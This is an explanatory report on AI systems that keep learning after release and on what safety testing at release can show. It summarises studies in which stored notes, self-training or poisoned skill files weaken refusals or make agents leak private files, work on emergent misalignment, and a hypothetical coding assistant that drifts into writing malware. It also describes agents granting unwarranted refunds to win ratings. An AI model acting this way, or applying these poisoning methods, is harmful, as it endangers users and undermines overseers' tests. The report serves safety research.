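# Models that keep learning after deployment, and what safety testing at release can establish about them

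## How deployed AI systems go on learning

Continual learning occurs when a deployed AI system's own experience changes its behaviour and those changes accumulate over time. A coding assistant does this if it keeps notes on a team's conventions, and a chatbot would do it if its developer used every conversation to adjust the underlying model. Developers and government testing bodies do most of their safety testing before release, on one fixed version. Once the system has changed in use, their results may no longer apply to the version people are running. How serious this is depends on what changes and how, and current systems differ considerably in both.

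### Train, freeze, test, deploy

Most current chatbots and agents (systems that act through software tools as well as answer questions) run on a large language model. This is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the network produces useful output. What the model has learned is stored in these weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

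Developers first train a model on a vast body of text. They then fine-tune it, adjusting the weights further with smaller, chosen sets of examples. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, people or an automatic grader score them, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely during this later stage.

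In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), Fazl Barez describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and says the freezing is easy to overlook although a great deal depends on it. The developer stops training the model, an AI security institute tests it and writes a report, and the developer releases that same model. Users' conversations don't change its weights, so the report remains valid until the developer replaces the model with a new checkpoint, which the developer can also test before release. Barez adds that outsiders know little about how often developers make such replacements.

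*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes a system's output as a random draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). Here x is the user's input, and z is everything inside the system that can influence its next output: the weights, any saved notes and the earlier turns of the conversation. A frozen system carries nothing over from one interaction to the next, so z keeps the value it had at release and the distribution depends only on x. A tester who enters x a thousand times in March therefore samples the same distribution as any user who enters it in September. In a system that learns, z has changed by turn t of session s, and the same input can produce a different distribution of outputs. Freezing guarantees only that testers sample the same system that people later use; they can still choose the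 wrong questions or ask too few.

Developers freeze models partly because training on new material can abruptly erase what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The new training changes the same weights that hold the older knowledge. *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic survey of the field published by Transformer, traces the first observations to tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and reports that the problem persists in large language models and may get worse with size. But in the slides for a talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan calls forgetting less of an issue now, because large models have more capacity and suffer less interference, and because developers can mix old training data in with the new. Developers can also confine the new learning to an add-on. The popular method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps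 the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of extra ones.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Transformer describes the same remedies but calls them workarounds. Chan herself classes a LoRA adapter as a single-step solution. An adapter shows that a model can take in one batch of new material safely enough, but not that it can take in one batch after another for a year.

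Besides preventing forgetting, freezing a model protects it from harmful changes through user feedback. If a model updated whenever a user gave it feedback, Transformer points out, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training eventually.

### Three places where learning can sit

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the mechanisms of continual learning by where the system stores what it has learned. The shortest-lived learning is stored in the context window, the text that the model processes at once. Each turn of a conversation is added to that text, so a correction in the third message affects the tenth answer, but the effect is gone when the session ends. A session can still be long. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had room for roughly two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels according to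 Transformer.

Stored memory lasts longer. It is text or other data that a system writes, keeps between sessions and reads later, while its weights stay fixed. Examples include the memory features of chatbots, files that an agent edits for itself, and the reusable instruction files known as skills. Another is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and copies the relevant passages into the context window. A saved note affects the model only when it is copied into the context window. It may sit unused for weeks before a query retrieves it and changes an answer, so a tester who never sends such a query will see no change.

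The third place is the weights. Weight updating means changing a deployed model's weights in response to what happens in use, and the change then affects every later answer without a retrieval step. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include changes to an agent's architecture, meaning how the models inside it connect. Their categories overlap in places. For instance, they treat updating a retrieval index as partly a parameter change. A single product can also combine all of these mechanisms.

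It also matters whether users share what the system learns. The contents of the context window normally concern one user. With stored memory and weights, a developer can keep a separate store or set of weights for each user, or use everyone's experience to update one common version. Shared learning produces one current version at any moment, which a tester can in principle examine. When learning is private, each instance (one running copy with its own memory or weights, serving one user or organisation) changes separately, so a million users may mean a million versions, all descended from the same release baseline, the exact version that testers examined before release. Many business systems fall between these cases. For example, a bank's support agent might learn from all of the bank's customers and from nobody else.

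### Whether memory counts

Writers disagree about what continual learning covers. Barez uses the term only for changes to a model's weights. He writes that when ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks the name up, and the model itself does not change. He makes this distinction because someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from the weights.

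Pacchiardi, Barez and colleagues count memory, retrieval and even the accumulation of text within one session as continual learning. They start from the assumption behind release testing, that the same input gets the same distribution of outputs at any time and for any user. A growing store of notes breaks that assumption just as an altered weight does. They exclude fine-tuning that a user deliberately starts and new versions that a provider releases, because these are one-off acts and the paper is about continuous, autonomous adaptation.

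The wider definition is better for deciding whether a release test still describes the system in use. In the notation above, both kinds of change affect z, and a user who gets a different answer has no reason to care which part of z changed. Barez's distinction becomes useful later, when somebody has to find a harmful change and remove it. The wider definition's exclusion of new versions is harder to defend. A provider that releases a retrained model once a year has clearly issued a new version. But if the provider retrains on its users' reactions every few days, the product looks from outside very much like a system that learns from use, even though each release is a deliberate act. Where experience from deployment drives the updates and their effects accumulate, it seems more sensible to count the whole process as continual learning, whatever the provider calls each step.

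### What products do at the end of 2026

All chatbots learn within a session. Stored memory is now common too. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the multi-session memory of OpenAI's ChatGPT and the memory that Anthropic introduced in 2025 for teams using its model Claude. Transformer describes Claude's version as a separate database of information from past chats, which the model can consult much as it would a file attachment. Agents keep richer memories. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that the memory service in Foundry, its platform for building and running agents, would store procedural memory, or knowledge of how to carry out a task. Microsoft also added time-to-live controls, which set how long an entry lasts.

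Meta is promoting memory as a feature of Muse Wonder, a model it released on 12 October 2026. The company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the model can carry information across "days, weeks, months", according to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). The model is due to power the paid version of Meta's personal agent. Wang calls the feature active memory, a name that does not indicate where the information is stored. It is probably kept as stored text, since that is how the other companies do it.

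Some products also update model weights based on use. The makers of the code editor Cursor, for example, retrain a shared model on users' responses to its suggestions. Marketing claims about such learning need careful reading, however. Microsoft's *The signals loop* describes GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, as a product that improves rapidly through feedback, and refers to continuous fine-tuning. But the training data Microsoft names for one Copilot model are more than 400,000 samples from public code repositories, followed by reinforcement learning on synthetic examples that its staff wrote by hand. On this description, the model has been updated frequently but has not learned much from its own deployment. Microsoft reports that users kept over 30% more of the suggested code, but it changed the editor's interface in the same release, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to retraining.

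Microsoft's November 2026 announcement on the "continuous improvement" of agents raises the same difficulty, and the documents behind it make fairly clear what changes. The process starts from traces, which record the request, reasoning, tool calls and answer in each run of an agent. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes a loop in which developers establish what a good answer looks like, identify a recurring failure in the traces, test a candidate fix, and compare the candidate with the version now running. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that experts can also rate and comment on traces, and their judgments feed into the next round. The Agent Optimizer proposes the fixes. According to Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026), it generates instructions, skills, tools and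 model configurations. So the usual change is to the text and settings around the model, or to which model the agent uses.

*Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail agent that a customer asked to cancel a $33 order placed four hours earlier. The agent promised a full refund, although its instructions set a $5 fee after two hours, and the logs recorded no error. A component called Skill Optimization samples traces, the records of such interactions, and labels each one acceptable or in need of improvement. An analyst model then drafts a lesson that must quote the trace, and the software discards any quotation it cannot find there. A planner combines the remaining lessons into a new or revised skill, which is a plain file of instructions kept alongside the agent's main prompt. If the developer has set up an evaluation, the software compares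 the candidate with the current agent on traces not used in the drafting. Accepted skills are saved as versions that nobody can edit. On Microsoft's internal benchmarks, the skills raised scores by an average of 9.2 points, but no outside group has checked this figure.

This process does not train any model. The developer decides whether to attach the skill and can go back to the previous version, and Brady states that the Agent Optimizer never changes a production agent automatically. Under the strict wording of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the loop would therefore not count as autonomous adaptation. It does, however, turn experience in deployment into lasting changes in behaviour, which accumulate over successive rounds. Each version that a developer ships becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so after ten rounds the agent has passed ten comparisons, each with the version before it,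 but the current version may never have been compared with the release baseline.

Foundry also offers a separate way to change a model's weights. In June, Microsoft (2026) had distinguished non-parametric learning (the optimizer and skills) from parametric learning (further training of the model). The November release put Programmed Training into public preview, in which the customer writes the training procedure and Microsoft supplies the computing power. Dotson describes its purpose as reinforcement learning on an organisation's own data. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) notes that Insights, the tool that finds failures in traces, was generally available, while the optimizer and the training options were still in preview.

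### Models that change their own weights

In research systems, the updates go further and involve people less. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025, as a method in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. Google's Titans architecture, from December 2024, runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model. The small network adjusts its own weights in real time whenever the input differs from what it predicted. Titans is therefore an intermediate case, because weights change during use but only in the network designed for that purpose.

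*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, was given access to its own weights and to its graded answers on practice maths problems. Working in sessions, the model could write code to inspect and replace weights, read its own internal activity on chosen texts, and run itself up to 20 times. The researchers blocked every ordinary training method. One tool they supplied computes W − αuuᵀW, where W is a matrix of weights, u is a direction in the model's internal activity and α is a fraction. This reduces W's output along u by the fraction α. To check an edit, the model answered the same problems with and without it, using the same random seeds to limit the effect of chance. In a stricter version, the researchers' software also tested the edit once on reserved problems,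 and the model then submitted or withdrew it.

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that had not been used in any session, and another reached 61.3%. These gains are real by Fan and colleagues' tests, but their broader claims are too strong. They write that accuracy only rises over eight consecutive sessions. Five of the eight ended in withdrawal, and every session started from the original weights, so the gains do not build on one another. The rising curve consists of three submitted edits, each better than the last. If the sessions were otherwise independent, three results would fall into ascending order by chance one time in six. The improvement is also narrow. The unedited model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case printing the same sentence 549 times, and fewer answers ended that way after the edit. The Rio Times, whose automated newsroom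 produced its account, found no independent replication. It also describes an earlier experiment at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model and stopped its endless repetition, but could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

This experiment shows that a mid-sized model can, under supervision, make useful changes to its own weights for solving maths problems. It is not yet continual learning, because nothing accumulates and the experience comes from a practice set. A smaller model in the same experiment, with 9 billion weights, submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The paper recommends that a person confirm every self-made model before anyone uses it, after it has been evaluated for safety as well as for the task.

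### How near weight updating for each user is

Informed observers disagree widely about how soon AI systems will be capable of continual learning. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a huge problem that the field would not solve within the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said that August that his company had some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer, which collects these statements, also quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that scaling up present systems alone will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Barez thought in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still pretty far off by the standards of AI. Chan expects advances soon and asks her audience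 to consider two scenarios. In one, every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute on the company's business. In the other, half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

These people are partly answering different questions. Lambert thinks long contexts and good notes will be enough without updating weights. Douglas's prediction could come true in that way, and Barez's prediction about weights could still hold. On the narrower question of whether weights will change separately for each user, the products of late 2026 support the sceptics. Memory features store text, Cursor's retraining updates a shared model, and self-editing remains experimental.

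A LoRA adapter takes about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer, so a company could afford to store one for each customer. It is harder to accumulate many small updates without the model forgetting what it learned earlier, and to decide whose feedback should change the model. Chan thinks safety testing could also impede deployment, because current evaluations cost too much to run continually. Separate weights for each organisation will probably come first, because an organisation can pay for a training run and has staff to check the result. Programmed Training is already a step in that direction.

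### Describing a particular system

The table gives answers to six questions for each of the main kinds of learning described above. Product names such as "active memory" or "continuous improvement" provide little of this information.

| | Current session | Chatbot memory | Foundry skill | Weight updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Text in the context window | Saved notes about a user or task | An instruction file beside the agent's prompt | The model's weights, or an add-on such as a LoRA adapter |
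| What triggers it? | Each new turn | Something in a conversation, or a user's request | An optimization run on traces, then a developer's approval | A training run on feedback; in research, an edit by the model |
| How often? | Constantly, until the session ends | Potentially in every session | Whenever the developer adopts a new version | Occasionally in most products; every minute in Chan's scenario |
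| Who shares it? | Normally one user | Usually one user or team | Everyone who uses that agent | All users of a common model, or a single instance |
| Can people read it? | Yes | Usually, where the store holds text | Yes, with a reason for each change | Not directly |
| Can someone reverse it? | It lapses by itself | Yes, by deleting the note | Yes, by returning to the previous version | By restoring an earlier checkpoint; no reliable way to remove one lesson alone |

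## How learning from use changes tested behaviour

A release test may show that a system refuses harmful requests, behaves decently when nobody asks for harm, lacks some dangerous skill and does its ordinary job well. Learning from use can change any of these. Researchers have repeatedly measured weaker refusals, both in systems that update their weights and in systems that only keep notes. There is much less research on skills gained or lost after release.

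### The coding assistant that stops refusing

Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, testers establish that it refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals who need the code for penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points). Most are telling the truth. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that users who object are usually legitimate. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it.

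Suppose, for illustration, that 98 of every 100 users who object to a refusal are honest. Let q be the share who are not, B the benefit of helping an honest user, and H the harm done by helping a dishonest one. Helping everyone who objects is worthwhile only if (1 − q)B > qH. With q at 0.02, CodeBot should keep refusing whenever H is more than 49 times B, which is probably the case for working malware. But the training data doesn't include H, because a criminal who gets his malware is as satisfied as an honest tester, and the victims take no part in the conversation. Compliance therefore gets good feedback from all 100 users, and would do so even if half of them were lying. Barez describes a system that learns a true pattern and applies it too widely, but a system trained on user satisfaction could learn to comply even if the pattern were false. OpenAI had a milder problem of this kind in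 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users.

The original test might also miss the change. If testers send each harmful request once and stop at the refusal, they won't see that CodeBot has learned to comply after an objection. The example is a thought experiment, but experiments since 2023 bear on its main premise.

### Refusals after weight updates

Catastrophic forgetting can affect safety training too, because nothing in the network protects the weights that produce refusals from later training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets weakened models' safety training, though less than harmful data did. A customer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose could therefore unintentionally undo some of the safety behaviour the developer had tested.

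*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied models that generate their own training material, which is closer to continual learning than a single training run is. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model alternately sets itself coding problems and solves them. Shao and colleagues ran 200 steps of this training and tested the model every ten steps on a standard set of harmful prompts. The share of safe responses drifted downwards throughout, although the self-made problems contained nothing openly harmful. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its starting level.

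Some of these were base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned to refuse, so their decline may be weak evidence about a finished product. In the same study, AgentGen's safety score also fell. This result is more relevant because AgentGen started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A third system, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had recently failed. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

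### A narrow lesson that spreads

Lost refusals make a model more willing to do harm on request, whereas emergent misalignment makes a model trained on one narrow task behave badly on subjects that the training never touched. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, in work published in a journal in 2026, after finding that models fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned in other domains. The resulting behaviour depends on the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend towards seeking control and violating privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a harmless example of a similar effect, in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model mention goblins more often.

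Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts findings that separately fine-tuned models show similar patterns of internal activity when they misbehave, and that strengthening or weakening those patterns changes the behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned it would be on particular questions afterwards. Both findings fit the idea that narrow training amplifies a general tendency already present in the model, instead of teaching many bad habits separately. If so, a sufficiently good release test might detect the tendency in advance. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence for a stable internal signature.

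The effect is also less universal than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Most models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Where customers could not inspect intermediate checkpoints, a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

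Early stopping suits a training run that has an end. A system that learns from use keeps training unless somebody sets a limit, and at each moment, fitting recent experience a little more closely will look like an improvement. Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules and found none that fitted the narrow data equally well with clearly less damage elsewhere, so early stopping seems to work by giving up some of that fit.

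Misalignment is also hard to measure. Rescoring identical answers with a different judge or threshold can change the reported rate substantially, and the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few well-behaved training examples seemed to reverse the misalignment at once, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the experimenters had evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned, recover and become misaligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites three remedies that did reduce misalignment overall, but what remained appeared in response to contextual triggers. Some of these triggers were entirely ordinary prompts, and a tester who happened not to use them would pass the model.

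Almost all of this work uses prepared sets of bad examples. A comparable case in deployment would be a coding assistant that learned from a careless team's insecure code, but there the bad examples would be mixed with many good ones. It is unclear how far the laboratory results apply to such a mixture.

### Harmless notes, weaker refusals

An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its model's weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B attempt a set of software repair tasks for three rounds and write down the strategies that worked. When they then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which it produced what the requester wanted, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25% of requests with the notes, the agent neither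 refused nor succeeded. Adding an instruction to treat the notes as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, repeated the idea with seven models. Their agents first gathered experience from harmless web or household tasks, then met harmful ones with the three most relevant entries from memory added to the prompt. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, before and after. (BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench are sets of web tasks; SafeAgentBench consists of instructions to a simulated household robot.)

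| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web part) | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
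| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 comparisons show a change in the same direction, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the change varies widely. On Agent-SafetyBench, the two smallest models changed by less than two percentage points, which would be weak evidence on its own. All seven models predate 2026, so the exact rates will not describe current models.

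A longer prompt can itself impair a model, so Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37% at the start, 51% with experience and 38% with the extra instructions, which indicates that the content of the notes caused the rise. Notes from harmless tasks record how to complete them and contain no refusals, so each note makes the agent slightly more inclined to act. Retrieving more notes made the effect stronger. When the memory also held refusals of harmful tasks, the rise was much smaller, but the agent began to fail at legitimate tasks.

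Agents can also rearrange their own procedures. Shao and colleagues ran a program that searched for better ways to organise an agent's steps on ordinary coding problems. After 20 rounds, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%. The procedure the program selected looked safe, since it only generated three answers and combined them into one. But it favoured the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be a working malicious program instead of a harmless simulation.

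The same study provides weaker evidence about tools that agents write and reuse. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases when they reused a self-made tool on a second, more sensitive task. About half of those failures came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest from careless use of a sound one. But the main results include no agents that started afresh on the second task, so they don't show how much reuse contributed to the unsafe behaviour.

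Drift can also follow different time courses. Self-training eroded safety gradually, while in Zhao and colleagues' experiments attack success rose early and then mostly levelled off. In Shao and colleagues' study, a simulated customer-service agent was stable for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had fallen sharply. Each score is based on ten test questions, so the exact shape of the fall is uncertain, but the trigger is clear from the logs.

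A narrow lesson can also spread through stored memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that once an agent rewrites a user's claim as guidance for itself, it applies that guidance outside the original subject. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models to see whether harmless facts about a user leak into unrelated tasks or make the model agree too readily. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain that information legitimate in its original context becomes unsafe when the system keeps it longer, applies it more widely or gives it more authority than it had there, for example by obeying a remark it was only permitted to store.

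In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), adding a short biography of the user tended to increase refusals of harmful tasks, especially when the biography disclosed a mental health condition. Several models also refused more harmless tasks. The experiment used fixed profiles rather than accumulated experience, but it shows that more memory does not always lead to fewer refusals.

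### Poisoned memory and biased feedback

Poisoning means altering data or feedback so that a system learns behaviour the attacker wants. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list stored memory, retrieved documents and tool descriptions among the possible targets. The harm may look just like the results of innocent use, which makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether poisoning has occurred.

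Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, measured how far poisoned experience persists in agents that write their own skills. Each agent worked through nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones. The experimenters then erased everything except the skill files and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 wrote at least one unsafe skill, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. A typical unsafe skill combined a useful routine with a step that sent private files to an outside address, so a later user who asked only for the routine got both. On average, harm occurred in 13.1% of new-session tasks, but it almost never occurred when the agents had kept no skills.

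All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the combinations are less varied than one might expect from their number. Harm differed greatly by learning method. It reached 30.7% with one method, while another wrote unsafe skills that caused no harm in any new session, according to the main judge.

The study also contains the clearest case of harmless use causing little change. Average harm fell to 1.5% when the experimenters replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from malicious exposure, which is too strong a claim given their own figures. In a separate test of two combinations, harm was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three, and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% starting point is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average. The increase after three tasks is still large, and it suggests that an attacker would not need much access.

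*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, started with a contaminated memory, which mixed correct entries with misleading ones on subjects such as health and finance. The test ran for three rounds, and the system stored its answers from each round for use in the next. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice. This user, who is not an attacker, resembles CodeBot's customers more closely than anything else in these experiments, although the learning takes place in stored memory.

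Most of the harmful behaviour was present in the first round, when Llama 3.3 70B gave a harmful or misleading answer to 82% of the questions. Without the biased user, its rate hardly changed, ending at 81%, and the rates for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 were similarly flat. With biased feedback, Llama's rate rose from 83% to 90%, and DeepSeek's ended at 89%, compared with 81% without it. In this setting, accumulating their own answers had little effect on these models, while rewarding the bad answers had a moderate effect. In tasks that used software tools, rates often rose even without feedback, for example from 77.1% to 89.2% for Qwen3-32B. Since each round used new questions, some of that rise could reflect harder questions.

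Agents that look for new tools online can also pick up malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Of the six models tested, the most careful refused 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety before starting raised that rate to 69.0%, so the agents could recognise much of the danger but rarely looked for it unprompted.

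### Skills gained and skills lost

Testers sometimes judge a system safe because it can't do something harmful. CodeBot, for instance, passes its release test partly because it has limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. It then spends six months learning from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them than it was when tested. A tester who checked only whether it still refuses malware requests would miss this increase in ability.

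The best evidence that such a change can turn a safe result into an unsafe one comes from Zhao and colleagues, who read the cases in which stored experience had made a safe response unsafe and sorted them by cause. On the household tasks, 38.9% of these cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26.5% for GPT-4o were due to formatting. The agent had learned from its notes to write instructions in a form the simulator accepted, so it completed a harmful task at which it had previously failed. Its earlier responses in these cases had been scored as safe only because it was unable to complete the task.

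Skill can also carry over between subjects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the finding that computer code in a model's initial training data improves its reasoning in ordinary language. If experience in deployment has similar effects, testing only the skills a system practises will not be enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite cases where training makes models worse, such as catastrophic forgetting after specialised fine-tuning and training that weakens a model's use of the context it is given. The self-editing models in Fan and colleagues' experiment also showed both gains and losses. All these results come from deliberate training or supervised editing. They make it plausible that a deployed learner would gain and lose skills unevenly, but they do not give a rate.

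### Three proposed routes to changed goals

The experiments so far measure what systems do. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, proposes three ways learning could change what an AI system is trying to achieve.

One concern is that developers lose control over how a system generalises. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, a system that keeps learning trains on whatever its job rewards. The post compares it with people paid by the billable hour, who may become less honest about their time. Emergent misalignment supports part of this argument because it shows that narrow rewards can have broad effects. The studies of self-improving agents show that safety can decline even when the lessons they learn aren't harmful. But neither shows that a system has acquired a lasting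 goal. An agent that refuses less often may simply be following the examples in its notes, and the change may disappear when someone deletes them.

The second proposed route is reflection. The post uses Richard Ngo's idea of value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as a utilitarian might replace many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. An AI system might begin this process when helpfulness and honesty conflict, when human preferences are unclear, or because its developer encourages it. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic hopes that the model will examine its values and find that it endorses them. A system that learns can then keep the conclusions it reaches.

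This route is conjecture, and according to the post, several researchers doubt its view. An agent can think hard about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth achieving. The result would not necessarily be bad either, since reflection has also led people to extend their moral concern to animals.

The third route is the spread of goals between instances through shared memory or shared weight updates. The cases observed so far are indirect, with some chatbot personas persuading users to post prompts that recreate the same persona elsewhere. The post draws on an argument by Alex Mallen that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an instance that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Mao and colleagues show that a saved procedure can cause harm in a session that was never exposed to its source, but their experiment tested procedures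 rather than values, and nothing in it tried to copy itself.

The post argues that all three routes are much more dangerous when updates are unlimited in size and unreadable by people. For that reason it generally favours storing learning as text, though it notes that an agent can copy text files into new instances more easily than weights. It also describes how the routes might combine. A system could pick up a bad tendency while working, turn it into a consistent goal by reflecting on it, and pass the goal on through shared memory. Only the first step has experimental support, mostly from fine-tuning on examples that researchers chose for the purpose.

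## What a release test proves about later versions

Use can weaken a system's refusals and add to its skills, so the value of a release test depends on what the testers claim. A careful claim names the version they tested, the inputs they used, a limit on the failure rate and a level of confidence. Each later update weakens that claim, and testers can calculate by how much only by running the new version. If the update changes the model's weights, no amount of testing on the old version can guarantee how the new one will behave.

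### Wording the claim

Suppose testers send CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, 3,000 requests for malware, and it refuses every one. Let p be its true failure rate, meaning the share of such requests it would fulfil if the testers could send an unlimited number. If the requests are independent, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 0.1%, and smaller when p is higher. So either p is no more than about 0.1%, or the testers saw a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on p.

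If n prompts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the absence of cases does not mean the drug carries no risk. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean prompts, while 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes 29,956. One failure among the 3,000 prompts would raise CodeBot's bound to about 0.16%.

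The testers could therefore write: "CodeBot 1.0, with an empty memory, fulfilled none of 3,000 malware requests drawn at random from our test collection, as scored by our grader. With 95% confidence, it fulfils no more than 0.1% of requests of that kind." This claim covers only version 1.0 with an empty memory, on malware requests like those in the collection, as scored by that grader.

Testers who run a model with an empty memory are testing what a new customer receives, but not what that customer will be using after the model has saved six months of notes.

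The kind of request tested matters because real users may ask different things. Kaur points out that a clean result on test inputs puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the two sets of inputs are alike. A system could fail on the requests that the test collection rarely includes. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, similarity averaged 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. This comparison covers ordinary traffic, and real attacks may resemble the benchmarks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

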